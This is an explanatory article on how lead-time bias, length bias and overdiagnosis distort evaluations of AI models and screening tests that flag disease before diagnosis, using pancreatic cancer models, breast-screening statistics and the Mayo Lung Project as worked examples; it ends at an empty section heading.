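# Lead-time bias in evaluating AI models that flag disease before diagnosis

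## Early detection from data collected before a diagnosis

In screening research, lead-time bias makes patients whose disease is found early by a test seem to survive longer, because their survival is counted from an earlier diagnosis, whether or not they die any later. Researchers who build artificial intelligence (AI) models to detect disease also use the term more loosely, for accuracy that a model owes to data from just before a diagnosis, when the disease is often advanced and a doctor may already suspect it.

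Claims that AI can detect disease early have become common. In 2026 Mayo Clinic, the American hospital group, announced that its model REDMOD can help specialists detect pancreatic cancer on routine computed tomography (CT) scans up to three years before clinical diagnosis. Other teams make similar claims for health records and stored blood. In most of these studies, researchers run a model on old data from patients whose outcomes they already know, and no patient's care changes. Whether a patient flagged a year before diagnosis could have been diagnosed a year sooner depends on which data the model saw and what a doctor could have done with its output at the time.

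### One patient's timeline

A hypothetical 68-year-old woman learns in June 2025 that she has pancreatic cancer. The disease is a natural example because doctors usually find it late. Chari, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Heuriskance*, report that roughly 85% of tumours cannot be surgically removed at diagnosis.

Her cancer begins on a date nobody will know, perhaps in 2021. By early 2023, in this example, the tumour or its effects on the surrounding tissue have grown enough for some test to detect. In March 2024 a hospital scans her abdomen for a kidney stone, and the radiologist reports the stone and a normal pancreas. In March 2025 she develops abdominal and back pain, then jaundice. Her doctor starts a work-up, the blood tests, scans and biopsies used to look for a cause. On 1 June 2025 a pathologist confirms the cancer and the hospital records the diagnosis.

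In screening research, the preclinical detectable phase is the period when a test could find the disease but symptoms have not yet led to a diagnosis. Draisma and Rosmalen (2013), in *A note on the catch-up time method*, call its duration the sojourn time, which is a little over two years for this patient. They define lead time as the interval between detection by screening and the diagnosis that would have come without screening. Lead time cannot exceed sojourn time because no test can find a disease before it is detectable. Definitions of the endpoint vary slightly. *Methodological issues for determining intervals of subsequent cancer screening* uses the appearance of symptoms rather than the diagnosis, which matters for patients who wait months between the two. Time to diagnosis is the interval between a scan, sample or record and the recorded diagnosis, which is fifteen months for this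 patient.

The hospital's files contain the dates of the scan, the later tests and the diagnosis, but they include the date of the first symptoms only if the patient mentioned it and somebody wrote it down. In the retrospective studies that Chari and colleagues cite, severe symptoms such as pain, jaundice and loss of appetite begin in the last three months before diagnosis. The files don't show when the cancer began or when it became detectable, so nobody observes a patient's sojourn time. Nobody observes her lead time either, because it is the time between the diagnosis she received and one that did not happen.

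Geurts, Aarts and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the duration of the preclinical detectable phase in cancer screening*, explain that this duration is hard to measure because doctors treat a cancer once they find it, which interrupts its natural course. Statisticians can estimate average durations from screening programmes, but the estimates depend on the method. For colorectal cancer in a single French programme, the estimates Geurts and colleagues collected range from two to five years. The uncertainty is larger still for pancreatic cancer. *Quantifying the potential benefits of early detection for pancreatic cancer*, a simulation study, modelled the disease with mean sojourn times of three, five and ten years.

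The detectable phase also depends on the test. *Quantifying Overdiagnosis for Multicancer Detection Tests* points out that a screen-detectable cancer is defined partly by the technology that detects it, not by biology alone. If a model can measure a change in tissue texture that a radiologist cannot see, the same woman's cancer has a longer detectable phase with the model than with the radiologist. Much of the hope for AI in this field depends on lengthening that phase.

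### Opportunistic detection

Opportunistic detection means searching for a disease in data collected for another reason, such as a kidney-stone scan. Ordinary screening instead invites apparently healthy people to take a test. Garrett, Pickhardt and Summers (2025), in *Methodology for a fully automated pipeline of AI-based body composition tools*, argue that CT suits opportunistic detection because a body scan covers the organs of the whole torso, its measurements are objective and consistent across manufacturers' machines, and hospitals already perform many scans. Health records are also appealing because, as Chari and colleagues reckon, a routine software search through them costs almost nothing after the initial set-up.

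The drawback is that people with data on file are not a random sample of healthy people. Each had a reason for being scanned, and that reason can itself help predict disease. In *Opportunistic Screening for Pancreatic Cancer using Computed Tomography Imaging and Radiology Reports*, Le, Correa-Medero and colleagues (2025) studied 2,530 Mayo Clinic patients who were all later diagnosed with pancreatic cancer, using scans that doctors had ordered for other purposes. They tested how well different inputs could rank the patients by how soon the diagnosis came, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Measurements from the images scored 0.643, and the short text stating why the doctor ordered the scan scored 0.644. At a hospital that had contributed no training data, the text did better than the images, 0.639 against 0.589. These scores are modest, and the text may reflect earlier conditions such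 as pancreatitis as much as any suspicion of cancer. Still, a model with access to the request form can draw on some of what the doctor already knew or suspected.

### The usual retrospective study

Most studies of early detection by AI use the same design. Researchers search a registry or a hospital's files for patients with a confirmed diagnosis and retrieve their prediagnostic data, meaning scans, samples or records from before the diagnosis. They add controls, people who did not develop the disease during some period of follow-up, and usually match them to the patients on characteristics such as age and sex. Then they train a model on data from some of these people and test whether it can distinguish patients from controls among the rest.

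REDMOD is a typical case. According to BMJ Group, publisher of the journal *Gut*, where the study appeared, the team gathered abdominal scans from 219 patients at several hospitals. Radiologists had found no evidence of disease on the scans, but all the patients were later diagnosed with pancreatic cancer. The team compared them with 1,243 people, matched by age, sex and scan date, who had not developed the cancer up to three years later. The age matching was imperfect. The patients averaged 69 years and the controls 64, so a model that detected only the ageing of the pancreas would have had some advantage. *Accelerated Pancreatic Volume Loss as a Potential Pre-Diagnostic Imaging Biomarker* used the same design on a smaller scale. It compared earlier scans of 40 patients with those of 61 people who stayed free of the cancer, and found that the pancreas had shrunk faster in the patients.

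Researchers were testing blood markers on frozen samples long before AI, often in nested case-control studies. They follow a large group of people, store everyone's blood, and later analyse only the samples from those who fell ill and from matched controls in the same group. *Tasks and Experiences of the Prospective, Longitudinal, Multicenter MoMar (Molecular Markers) Study*, which followed 2,769 people with past exposure to asbestos, reports that this design saves money and that it reduces selection bias because patients and controls come from one population. Controls from a hospital archive may have come to the hospital for quite different reasons than the patients. The review *Ovarian cancer screening* describes an older study that tested 35 markers on blood from 118 women who were within six months of an ovarian cancer diagnosis, and from 951 controls. The best marker picked out 86% of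 the cancers, but every marker did worse on samples from longer before the diagnosis.

Retrospective studies are attractive because prospective ones are so slow. Chari and colleagues put the yearly incidence of pancreatic cancer in Americans over 50 at 0.04%. A team that recruited 100,000 of them and followed them for a year would see about 40 cases, fewer than many hospitals could quickly find in their own records.

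### Sensitivity, specificity, predictive value and AUC

The table below uses counts to define four measures that recur throughout this literature. It covers a hypothetical 100,000 people over 50, of whom 120 will be diagnosed with pancreatic cancer within three years, the rate that Chari and colleagues give. *The Efficacy of Electronic Health Record-Based Artificial Intelligence Models for Early Detection* (Makiev, Samoylenko and colleagues, 2026) is the source for the model's performance. It pooled the results of models that use health records alone.

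| | Cancer within three years | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the person | 75 | 12,485 | 12,560 |
| Model does not flag the person | 45 | 87,395 | 87,440 |
| Total | 120 | 99,880 | 100,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags: 75 of 120, or about 62%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it leaves alone, 87,395 of 99,880, or 87.5%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who turn out to have the disease. Here it is 75 of 12,560, or 0.6%, so that for every patient it finds the model raises about 166 false alarms. (The pooled sensitivity is itself very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 38% to 87%.)

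The model still has some use, but its false alarms far outnumber its true ones because people without the cancer outnumber people with it by more than 800 to one, and the model wrongly flags one in eight of them. In a study population with one patient for every six controls, the same model's predictive value would rise to about 45%. The REDMOD test set had roughly this mix, with 63 patients and 430 controls, according to the abstract in the French Institut national du cancer's entry for *Next-generation AI for visually occult pancreatic cancer detection in a low-prevalence setting*. The abstract describes the mix as a simulation of low prevalence, but the proportion of patients is about a hundred times the three-year rate in the general population over 50. *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*, a 2026 review, recommends that researchers report performance at the prevalence of the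 intended use.

The model need not be used on everyone over 50. Chari and colleagues cite a cohort of people with newly raised blood sugar, of whom 0.62% were diagnosed with pancreatic cancer within three years. In that group, the model in the table would have a predictive value of about 3% if its sensitivity and specificity held up. That assumption is optimistic, because a health-record model may already draw on signs of diabetes. But 3% might be enough. According to the cost-effectiveness analysis that Chari and colleagues rely on, a three-year risk above 1% to 2% would justify a CT scan. Whether a low predictive value is acceptable therefore depends on how much the follow-up test costs and how much harm it does.

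The fourth measure is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Most models produce a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which a score counts as a flag. A lower cut-off raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. The AUC summarises performance over all possible cut-offs. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen control, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. Makiev and colleagues reported a pooled AUC of 0.785. Because the AUC takes no account of how common the disease is, it is a poor guide to false alarms in practice. Among the studies in their review, one model had an AUC of 0.84 and a predictive value of 0.07%, while another, from a study that they rated as poor in quality, had an AUC of 0.81 and a predictive value of 68%.

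### Time to diagnosis is not lead time

Suppose a model flags the woman's pancreas on the kidney-stone scan of March 2024, fifteen months before her diagnosis. Her time to diagnosis is fifteen months, but her lead time depends on what would have happened after the flag. If a doctor had acted on it and a biopsy had confirmed the cancer two months later, the lead time would have been thirteen months. If the first work-up had shown nothing to biopsy and a repeat scan in December had revealed the tumour, the lead time would have been six months. If the doctors had found nothing and sent her home until the pain began, it would have been zero. The time to diagnosis is the same in all three cases and is only an upper limit on the lead time.

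The less favourable cases are plausible. Chari and colleagues warn that delays in diagnosis can use up the entire advantage, and that imaging performs poorly more than three to six months before a clinical diagnosis. According to the American Gastroenterological Association's *AI model flags pancreatic cancer on CT*, REDMOD aims at cancers that show no discernible mass even when experts look at the scan again, so a doctor who trusted the flag might have had no mass to biopsy. Some flagged scans may also contain no cancer yet, and the model may have recognised a pancreas at high risk of one. That would be predicting a disease rather than detecting it, though the prediction may still be valuable.

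Many papers nevertheless call the time to diagnosis the lead time. Le and colleagues use "minimum lead time of one year" to mean that every scan was taken at least a year before the diagnosis. The REDMOD abstract reports detection at "a median 475-day lead time", which is also the time from scan to diagnosis. Readers who know the term from screening will think the test would have made the diagnosis that much earlier.

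The figure of 475 days also depends more on when the scans were taken than on the model. The researchers had collected scans from between three months and three years before diagnosis. According to BMJ Group, 40% of the patients' scans dated from the last year of that span, 35% from the year before, and the rest from earlier. The median scan was therefore taken between 12 and 24 months before diagnosis. A program that flagged these scans at random would, on average, have detected cancer about as far ahead.

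## Lead time, length bias and overdiagnosis in screening

A longer lead time does not necessarily mean a longer life. Suppose a man will die of cancer at 70 whatever his doctors do. He survives three years after diagnosis if symptoms reveal the cancer at 67, and seven if a screening test finds it at 63. For a thousand men like him, screening raises five-year survival (the share of patients still alive five years after diagnosis) from 0% to 100%, although they all still die at 70. The whole apparent gain in survival comes from the four-year lead time, which the men spend as cancer patients.

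This is lead-time bias in its original sense, which concerns survival and not a model's accuracy. In screening, it usually occurs alongside length bias and overdiagnosis. Length bias arises because a test finds slow-growing disease more readily than fast-growing disease. Overdiagnosis is the detection of disease that would never have caused the patient symptoms or death. Much of the theory dates from the late 1960s, when trials of breast screening had begun to produce data.

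### The three-state model

In *On the theory of screening for chronic diseases* (1969), Zelen and Feinleib described chronic disease in three states. A person starts free of the disease, enters a preclinical state (the preclinical detectable phase), and reaches a clinical state when the disease is found without screening. They considered people who attend a single examination. In their main model, every preclinical case eventually becomes clinical unless it is detected and treated. They also examined a model in which some cases never advance.

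Their aim was to estimate the mean lead time from quantities that researchers can observe. They thought the evidence for early detection was thin. With only a few exceptions, they wrote, they knew of no chronic disease for which unambiguous evidence showed a significantly better prognosis after early detection. (Hanley, Liu and Saarela (2016), in *Fitting a Model of the Mortality Reductions Produced by One/Several Rounds*, reproduce the page.)

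Observable quantities include the number of cancers that a first screening finds and the number that doctors diagnose each year without screening. In a stable population, the proportion of people in the preclinical phase equals the rate at which people enter it multiplied by the average time they stay. If two people in every 1,000 enter each year and stay for three years, six in every 1,000 are in the phase on any given day. Researchers can divide the proportion by the entry rate to find the average stay, or mean sojourn time.

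The Health Insurance Plan of Greater New York ran an early randomised trial of breast screening. According to Draisma and Rosmalen, the first round found 2.73 cancers per 1,000 women, and the control group had 1.87 diagnoses per 1,000 women a year. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a mean sojourn time of about 1.5 years if the examination missed no cancers. If it missed a quarter of them, 3.64 women per 1,000 had cancer, and the mean is 1.9 years. Draisma and Rosmalen estimated sensitivity and sojourn time together, also using the cancers that appeared in the years after the screen, and found a mean sojourn time of 1.9 to 2.0 years.

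In *Lead time gained by diagnostic screening for breast cancer* (1968), Hutchison and Shapiro used preliminary findings from a screening trial to estimate that the preclinical phase lasts 20 months on average, counted from when mammography or a physical examination could first recognise the cancer. They noted that a single screening seldom catches a cancer that early, so the average lead time would often be shorter than 20 months. If the preclinical phase were the same length for every cancer, the average lead time would be exactly half of it, or 10 months. If the length varied, the average lead time would exceed 10 months by an amount proportional to the variance.

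### Mean lead time at a single screen

A short derivation explains both statements. Let S be the sojourn time and E[S] its average over all cases that arise. The derivation assumes that new cases begin at a steady rate, that the screening date is unrelated to anyone's disease, and that the test finds every case in the preclinical phase.

A case with a sojourn time of four years is in its preclinical phase on the day of the screen if that phase began in the previous four years, while a case with a sojourn time of one year must have entered it in the previous year. The chance of catching a case is therefore proportional to its sojourn time, S.

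For a case that the screen catches, the screening day is equally likely to fall anywhere in the phase. The lead time is the part of the phase that remains, so it averages S/2 for cases whose phase has length S.

To average over all the cases caught, each length has to count in proportion to its chance of being caught. That means multiplying S/2 by S, taking the average, and dividing by the average of the weights:

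mean lead time = E[S × S/2] / E[S] = E[S²] / (2E[S])

Because E[S²] equals the square of the mean plus the variance, the result equals E[S]/2 + Var(S)/(2E[S]). The first term is Hutchison and Shapiro's 10 months, and the second is what they add for variation among patients.

The same mathematics applies to any study that recruits people partway through an illness. *On the incidence-prevalence relation and length-biased sampling* (2008) uses terms from renewal theory, the branch of probability that deals with events such as the failure and replacement of machine parts. The time from onset to recruitment is the backward recurrence time, and the time from recruitment to the endpoint is the forward recurrence time, which in screening is the lead time.

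Most studies consider a range bounded by two cases. If every patient has the same sojourn time, the mean lead time is half the mean sojourn time. If sojourn times follow an exponential distribution, E[S²] is twice the square of the mean, so the mean lead time equals the mean sojourn time. For a mean sojourn time of 20 months, the mean lead time is therefore 10 months in the first case and 20 in the second. Sojourn times with the same mean but more variation than the exponential would give a longer mean lead time.

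With exponential sojourn times, the average lead time equals the average sojourn time, even though a screen usually arrives partway through the phase. This happens because the cases it catches have longer phases than average. If sojourn times average four years overall, they average eight years among the cases caught, and the screen arrives on average halfway through, which leaves four years. Draisma and Rosmalen give another explanation. An exponential distribution implies a constant chance of clinical diagnosis from one month to the next, however long the disease has been present, so the time remaining after the screen has the same distribution as the whole phase.

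*Estimate of overdiagnosis of breast cancer due to mammography*, an Italian study, uses this property to treat the mean sojourn time as the average lead time of the cancers that screening found. But the property depends on the assumed shape of the distribution, and a study that assumed a different shape could halve the estimated lead time without changing the mean sojourn time.

### Length bias

Suppose 100 fast-growing and 100 slow-growing tumours arise in a population each year, and the fast ones are detectable for one year before symptoms and the slow ones for four. On the day of a single screen, 100 fast tumours and 400 slow ones are detectable. Slow tumours therefore make up 80% of those the screen finds, although they are only half of those that arise.

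The mean lead time is half a year for the fast tumours and two years for the slow ones. Fast tumours make up 20% of those found and slow ones 80%, so the overall mean is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.7 years. The formula gives the same figure, because the average of 1² and 4² is 8.5, and 8.5 / (2 × 2.5) = 1.7. If the screen had found equal numbers of each kind, the mean would have been 1.25 years.

Length bias affects survival if tumours that grow slowly before diagnosis also tend to grow slowly afterwards. If fast tumours in the example kill patients two years after symptoms would have appeared, and slow ones eight years after, patients who are not screened survive an average of five years from diagnosis. Patients found by screening survive an average of 6.8 years from the date when symptoms would have appeared, because most of them have slow tumours. Adding the lead time of 1.7 years brings their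 survival from diagnosis to 8.5 years. Screening therefore appears to add 3.5 years of survival, even though it has not extended anyone's life.

It is hard to establish how strongly sojourn time and survival are linked in real cancers. In *Assessing the impact of early detection biases on breast cancer survival*, Roso-Llorach, Forné and colleagues (2014) simulated the lives of 100,000 Catalan women at a time, under several screening schedules. In one set of simulations, they assumed that screening did not postpone death, and lead time alone added 4.2 to 4.8 years to the median survival of women whose cancers were found by screening. Length bias added nothing when survival was unrelated to sojourn time. It added 0.9 to 1.7 years when the rank correlation between the two was 0.11, and 1.8 to 3.1 years when it was 0.2. Roso-Llorach and colleagues could not test which correlation was right, so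 the simulations show how sensitive survival is to length bias but not how large the bias really is.

Screening can prolong lives even when lead-time and length bias exaggerate its benefit. *A stochastic model for calibrating the survival benefit* applied a statistical model to data from one arm of the Swedish Two-County trial of breast screening and from the screening service that followed it. The uncorrected results showed a 57% reduction in breast cancer deaths over 25 years. Correcting for both biases lowered this to 30%, with lead-time bias accounting for about 12 percentage points of the difference and length bias for about 15.

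Repeated screening changes both lead time and length bias, because each negative test limits how long a cancer found later can have been detectable. Prorok (1976), in *The theory of periodic screening I*, extended the theory to repeated screening. With the two kinds of tumour above and a perfect test every year, the second and later rounds would find every tumour of both kinds, so there would be no length bias among the detected cases. The mean lead time would be two years, with a mean of half a year for the fast tumours and three and a half for the slow ones. With a perfect test every two years, half of the fast tumours would cause symptoms between rounds. Two-thirds of the tumours found by screening would be slow, and the mean lead time would be about 2.2 years.

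In the simulations by Roso-Llorach and colleagues, length bias was also larger with screening every two years than with annual screening. Screen-detected cancers had mean sojourn times of 4.4 to 5.2 years, compared with 0.7 to 1.2 years for cancers that surfaced between screens. Opportunistic detection on a one-off scan is closer to a single screen than to an annual programme, so the cancers it finds would be strongly skewed towards slow-growing ones.

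### Overdiagnosis

Some diseases have a preclinical phase so long that the patient dies of something else before symptoms appear. De Munck, Eijkelboom and colleagues (2023), in *Method of primary breast cancer detection and the disease-free interval*, call overdiagnosis the most extreme form of length bias. Duffy and Parmar, in *Overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening*, describe a case as overdiagnosed when its lead time exceeds the patient's remaining years of life.

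An overdiagnosed cancer is one that nobody would ever have known about without the test. It differs from a false alarm because a pathologist who examines the tissue does see cancer. The tumour may have stopped growing, as in Zelen and Feinleib's model of disease that need not progress, or it may be growing too slowly to matter given the patient's age and health. Because treatment usually follows detection, doctors cannot observe which patients would have been better off untreated.

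Overdiagnosis depends on the patient's life expectancy as well as the tumour. Suppose lead times are exponentially distributed with a mean of four years. For a patient who would otherwise live for exactly ten more years, the chance that the lead time is longer than that is e^(−10/4), or about 8%. For a patient who would otherwise live for three, it is e^(−3/4), or about 47%. The same test therefore produces more overdiagnosis in older or sicker people, even if their tumours are no different.

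Overdiagnosis can greatly raise survival rates. If 400 of 1,000 cancer patients are alive after five years, survival is 40%. Suppose screening adds 500 patients with harmless cancers, all of whom are alive at five years. Survival is now 900 out of 1,500, or 60%, but the number of cancer deaths is the same.

Hutchison and Shapiro's figures may contain an early sign of overdiagnosis. They estimated that 2.2 women per 1,000 entered the preclinical phase each year, but only 1.6 per 1,000 in the unscreened control group developed clinical breast cancer. In a stable population, as many cancers should enter the preclinical phase each year as leave it. Hutchison and Shapiro attributed most of the gap to selection bias, but cancers that never left the phase would produce a gap in the same direction.

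A typical retrospective study of an AI model cannot directly measure overdiagnosis, because all its cases were diagnosed in ordinary care. Someone with a harmless cancer that was never diagnosed counts as a control, and if the model flags that person, the study records a false positive.

### The dispute over separating overdiagnosis from lead time

Researchers usually estimate overdiagnosis by comparing the number of cancers diagnosed before and after a screening programme begins. Screening raises the number at once because it brings diagnoses forward. The number should later fall below its usual level among women who have left the programme, because screening has already found some of the cancers that would have appeared then. Any excess that this later fall doesn't offset is overdiagnosis. It is hard to know how long to wait for the fall, or how much to subtract from the excess without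 waiting. Duffy and Parmar report that estimates for breast cancer range from less than 5% to around 50%.

Gøtzsche, Jørgensen and colleagues (2009), in *Estimation of lead time and overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening*, objected to the subtraction. They were responding to work by the statistician Stephen Duffy and others, which had reported that invasive breast cancer was 69% more common than expected in the screened age group seven years after screening began in Sweden. Adjusting for a lead time of 2.4 years and for the growing use of hormone replacement therapy reduced the excess to 39%.

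Gøtzsche and colleagues argued that only cancers that would have surfaced later have a lead time to subtract. Including overdiagnosed cancers makes the average lead time too long, and subtracting that average removes some of the overdiagnosis from the estimate. They preferred to measure the fall in cancers among older women directly, which requires no assumption about the average lead time. In data from five countries, the fall was small or absent, and they estimated overdiagnosis at 36% for invasive cancers and 51% when they included carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread into surrounding tissue. An excess of 51% would mean that one in three cancers diagnosed in a population offered screening was overdiagnosed.

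In 2013, Duffy and Parmar simulated screening every two years for women aged 50 to 69 in a population like that of England and Wales before screening began. They assumed an average lead time of 40 months and no overdiagnosis. In the first year, diagnoses among women in their fifties rose from 4,540 to 20,756. After 20 years, the screened age group still had 37% more cancers than without screening. The excess fell to 1% only after 30 years of observation, ten of them after the last screen, and only when the count included women up to 79. Lead time alone can therefore look like substantial overdiagnosis for decades. Duffy and Parmar noted that a Norwegian study had found an 18% excess after about ten years, close to the 19% that their simulation, adjusted for attendance, predicted with no overdiagnosis.

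Zahl (2014), in *Adjusting the incidence increase when screening for statistical lead time*, replied that the 40 months came from a method that counts overdiagnosed tumours. He distinguished "clinical" lead time, which covers only disease that would have become relevant and is about one year for breast cancer, from "statistical" lead time, which includes overdiagnosed tumours and is two to seven years. He argued that adjusting for statistical lead time will always produce an estimate of overdiagnosis close to zero.

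In a response published with Zahl's letter, Duffy said that the paper had calculated the effect of lead time, not estimated overdiagnosis. He added that other studies had found similar lead times without using overdiagnosed cancers. Some had explicitly separated them out, and one had used only interval cancers, which appear between screens and so are not found by screening. He thought Zahl's own method depended on assumptions that were difficult to verify.

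Zahl's logical point holds whenever researchers estimate lead time by counting all the cancers that screening finds. Using interval cancers avoids the circularity, although turning them into a lead time still takes a model. Duffy and Parmar's simulation assumed no overdiagnosis, so it cannot settle how much there is. It does weaken the case for measuring the later fall in diagnoses among older women after only seven or ten years. In the simulation, the first ten years of screening added 52,020 diagnoses in the screened age group and removed only 12,962 among older women, because most of the cancers in women in their seventies occurred in women who had been too old for the programme when it began. Researchers should therefore expect a small fall at that stage even if every extra cancer is an early diagnosis.

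The disagreement has lasted partly because the field lacks a common standard. In *Assessing risk of lead-time bias in studies of overdiagnosis*, Jacklyn, Bell and colleagues found no agreed systematic method for judging how much lead time might have distorted a study's estimate.

### Correcting survival for lead time

Many studies have survival times for patients found by screening but no randomised comparison. In 2008 Duffy and colleagues proposed a correction that is now common in such studies. It subtracts the estimated lead time from each screen-detected patient's survival. It assumes that sojourn times are exponentially distributed, with rate λ equal to one divided by the mean sojourn time.

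For a patient last known to be alive t years after diagnosis, the amount to subtract, as Abdulaal, Arhi and Ziprin (2020), in *Effect of Health Care Provider Delays on Short-Term Outcomes*, give it, is

(1 − e^(−λt)) / λ

This is the average lead time when any lead time longer than t counts as t. A patient followed for five years contributes at most five years of lead time, even if symptoms would have taken eight years to appear.

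A patient who died of the cancer needs a different formula. The disease must have become clinical before it killed, so the lead time was certainly shorter than t. The average lead time under that condition is

1/λ − t·e^(−λt) / (1 − e^(−λt))

The table applies both formulas with a mean sojourn time of four years, which *High-Risk Breast Cancer Screening in BRCA1/2 Carriers Leads to Early Detection* describes as typical.

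| Years from diagnosis to last contact or death | Subtract if alive | Years left | Subtract if died of the cancer | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 3.1 | 6.9 |

When follow-up is short, the correction removes most of a living patient's follow-up time, because symptoms would probably not have appeared yet. As follow-up lengthens, both corrections approach the full four years.

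The correction applies to groups and can be far off for an individual. The man who was diagnosed at 63 and died at 70 survived seven years after diagnosis, but four of those were lead time, so his corrected survival should be three years. The formula subtracts only about two and a half years, which gives four and a half.

Lead-time bias can have a large effect on published results. De Munck and colleagues followed 6,215 Dutch women diagnosed with breast cancer in 2005. Before correction for lead time, cancer recurred in women with screen-detected tumours at 0.56 times the rate in other patients. With a mean sojourn time of 4.3 years, the correction reduced ten years without a recurrence to 6.1 years and raised the ratio to 0.77, which removed roughly half of the apparent advantage.

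*Lead-Time Corrected Effect on Breast Cancer Survival in Germany* (Schumann, Hadwiger and colleagues, 2024) found an even bigger difference. Women diagnosed through mammography screening died at 0.23 times the rate of women diagnosed because of symptoms. Correcting for lead time raised the ratio to 0.36, and further adjustment for age, tumour grade and stage raised it to 0.84. Adjusting for stage may overcorrect, since screening is supposed to save lives by finding cancers at an earlier stage. The result also depended on the estimate of sojourn time. The fully adjusted ratio was 0.73 with shorter published estimates of about 2.5 to 3 years. With an estimate of 4.6 years it was 0.90, and the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

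The correction needs a good estimate of the mean sojourn time, but such estimates are easily biased. Researchers have to estimate the sojourn time and the test's sensitivity from the same data, and if a screen finds few cancers, the test may be poor or the cancers may be detectable only briefly. *How well can sensitivity and sojourn time be estimated* (2020) describes a simulated programme in which a model with exponential sojourn times estimated a mean of 2.2 years when the true mean was 2.5. When the test was less sensitive in younger patients, a model that assumed the same sensitivity at every age made their cancers falsely appear to have longer sojourn times.

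For slow cancers, the choice of model matters more. Draisma and Rosmalen used three methods to estimate the mean sojourn time from the Rotterdam data of a European prostate cancer screening trial. The estimates were 6.8, 8.2 and 11.6 years, and their 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. They concluded that uncertainty about the model was greater than the statistical uncertainty.

Critics also object to giving every patient the same expected sojourn time. Under the exponential assumption, the expected remaining lead time does not depend on tumour size or the date of the last negative screen, yet a large tumour is probably closer to causing symptoms than a small one. Schumann and colleagues cite a Swedish comparison by Abrahamsson and colleagues, who estimated lead times from tumour size, screening history and breast density. Their results differed little from Duffy's method for patients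 as a whole, but Duffy's method over-corrected for larger tumours. *Evaluation of the Slovenian Breast Cancer Screening Programme* used the newer approach and found a median lead time of 1.23 years, compared with a median of 2.8 years for an exponential distribution with a mean of four years.

Even a perfect lead-time correction would not remove length bias or overdiagnosis. Some researchers try to remove overdiagnosed patients separately. *What might explain deprivation-specific differences in the excess hazard*, an English study of breast cancer, excluded women whose estimated lead time was longer than their observed survival or their life expectancy. The exclusion therefore depends on the same assumed sojourn time as the lead-time correction.

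Lead time can also affect who enters a study. *An ongoing case-control study to evaluate the NHS breast screening programme* considers women who died of breast cancer on the same date. Those whose cancers were found by screening were diagnosed earlier, so a study that admits only women diagnosed after a certain year would tend to exclude them. It would then include too few women who had died despite screening, which would make screening look better than it was, and correcting survival times would not remove this bias.

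### Better survival without fewer deaths: the Mayo Lung Project

A randomised trial can avoid these corrections by comparing deaths between its arms. The Mayo Lung Project is the standard example of how much results for survival after diagnosis and mortality can differ. Marcus, Bergstralh and colleagues (2000) reported its long-term results in *Lung Cancer Mortality in the Mayo Lung Project*.

Between 1971 and 1976, the Mayo Clinic examined 10,933 male smokers for lung cancer. It then randomly assigned 9,211 men who had tested negative and were fit enough for surgery to two groups. It offered one group a chest X-ray and a test of coughed-up cells every four months for six years, and gave the other its ordinary advice to have both tests once a year. Marcus and colleagues later used national death records to follow the men until the end of 1996, for a median of 20.5 years.

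| | Screening every four months | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Men assigned | 4,618 | 4,593 |
| Lung cancers diagnosed by July 1983 | 206 | 160 |
| Five-year survival of those patients, counting only lung cancer deaths | 35% | 19% |
| Lung cancer deaths among those patients by the end of 1996 | 133 (65%) | 119 (74%) |
| Lung cancer deaths among all the men by the end of 1996 | 337 | 303 |
| Lung cancer deaths per 1,000 person-years | 4.4 | 3.9 |

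Five-year survival among lung cancer patients was nearly twice as high in the frequently screened group, yet more men in that group died of lung cancer. Among patients diagnosed by 1983, the screened group had more lung cancer deaths, but they made up a smaller percentage of its patients because it had 46 more patients.

The death rate was 13% higher in the screened group, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5% lower to 30% higher, so the trial does not show that screening caused any deaths. The interval also makes a substantial reduction in deaths unlikely. The trial compared frequent X-rays with occasional ones. In a questionnaire near the end of the trial, 72% of the men in the usual-care group reported that their last chest X-ray was between 1972 and 1984. Some of them may have benefited from it, which would have narrowed any difference between the groups.

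Marcus and colleagues concluded that screening had probably found some cancers of limited clinical relevance. Others have disputed this. In *Exploring the uncertainties of early detection results*, Shi, Tian and colleagues (2011) tested rival explanations with a computer simulation of lung cancer. Adding harmless cancers hardly improved the simulation's fit to the trial, but allowing for a higher initial risk of lung cancer among the screened men improved it significantly. Such an imbalance could have hidden a real benefit. However, Marcus and colleagues had adjusted for age, smoking, exposure to other carcinogens and earlier lung disease, which barely changed the comparison of death rates.

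The 46 extra cancers might also have been early diagnoses, and the usual-care group might eventually have had just as many. Nobody can check this, because the extended follow-up recorded deaths but not new diagnoses. The survival figures can't show which explanation is right, but under any of them, a doubling of five-year survival would have been a very poor guide to the number of lives saved.

*Lung cancer screening*, a review, describes another trial with a similar result. The British trial, published in 1968, offered 29,723 men a chest X-ray every six months for three years. A control group of 25,311 had one at the beginning and one at the end. Five-year survival was 23% for patients whose cancers the screening X-rays had found and 6% for patients in the control group. Lung cancer killed 62 men in the screened group and 59 in the smaller control group, and the annual death rates did not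 differ significantly.

### Why trials count deaths in everyone randomised

Survival from diagnosis is a weak measure of screening because the test changes both when people are diagnosed and who is diagnosed. A trial avoids both problems by measuring time from when people are assigned to groups and counting deaths among everyone assigned, including those who never develop the disease and those who decline the test. *Estimating the Benefits of Oral Cancer Screening* recommends death rates for this reason and notes that trials sometimes measure time from randomisation.

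An earlier diagnosis changes such a count only if it changes when or whether someone dies. For the thousand men who die at 70 whatever happens, the count is the same with or without the test. Length bias has no effect either, because random assignment gives both groups a similar mix of fast and slow tumours, and the count includes deaths from the fast ones that screening misses. Overdiagnosis increases the number of diagnoses but not the number of deaths from the disease, unless the treatment does harm.

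Screening trials have to be large and long because most participants never get the disease, and those who do may take years to die of it. In a paper that Hanley and colleagues excerpt, Lee and Zelen estimated that a trial needs about 10 to 15 years of follow-up to accumulate enough deaths. A trial of an AI tool would take just as long, and the tool's developers would probably have replaced the model several times before the trial ended.

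## When a model detects disease that is already present

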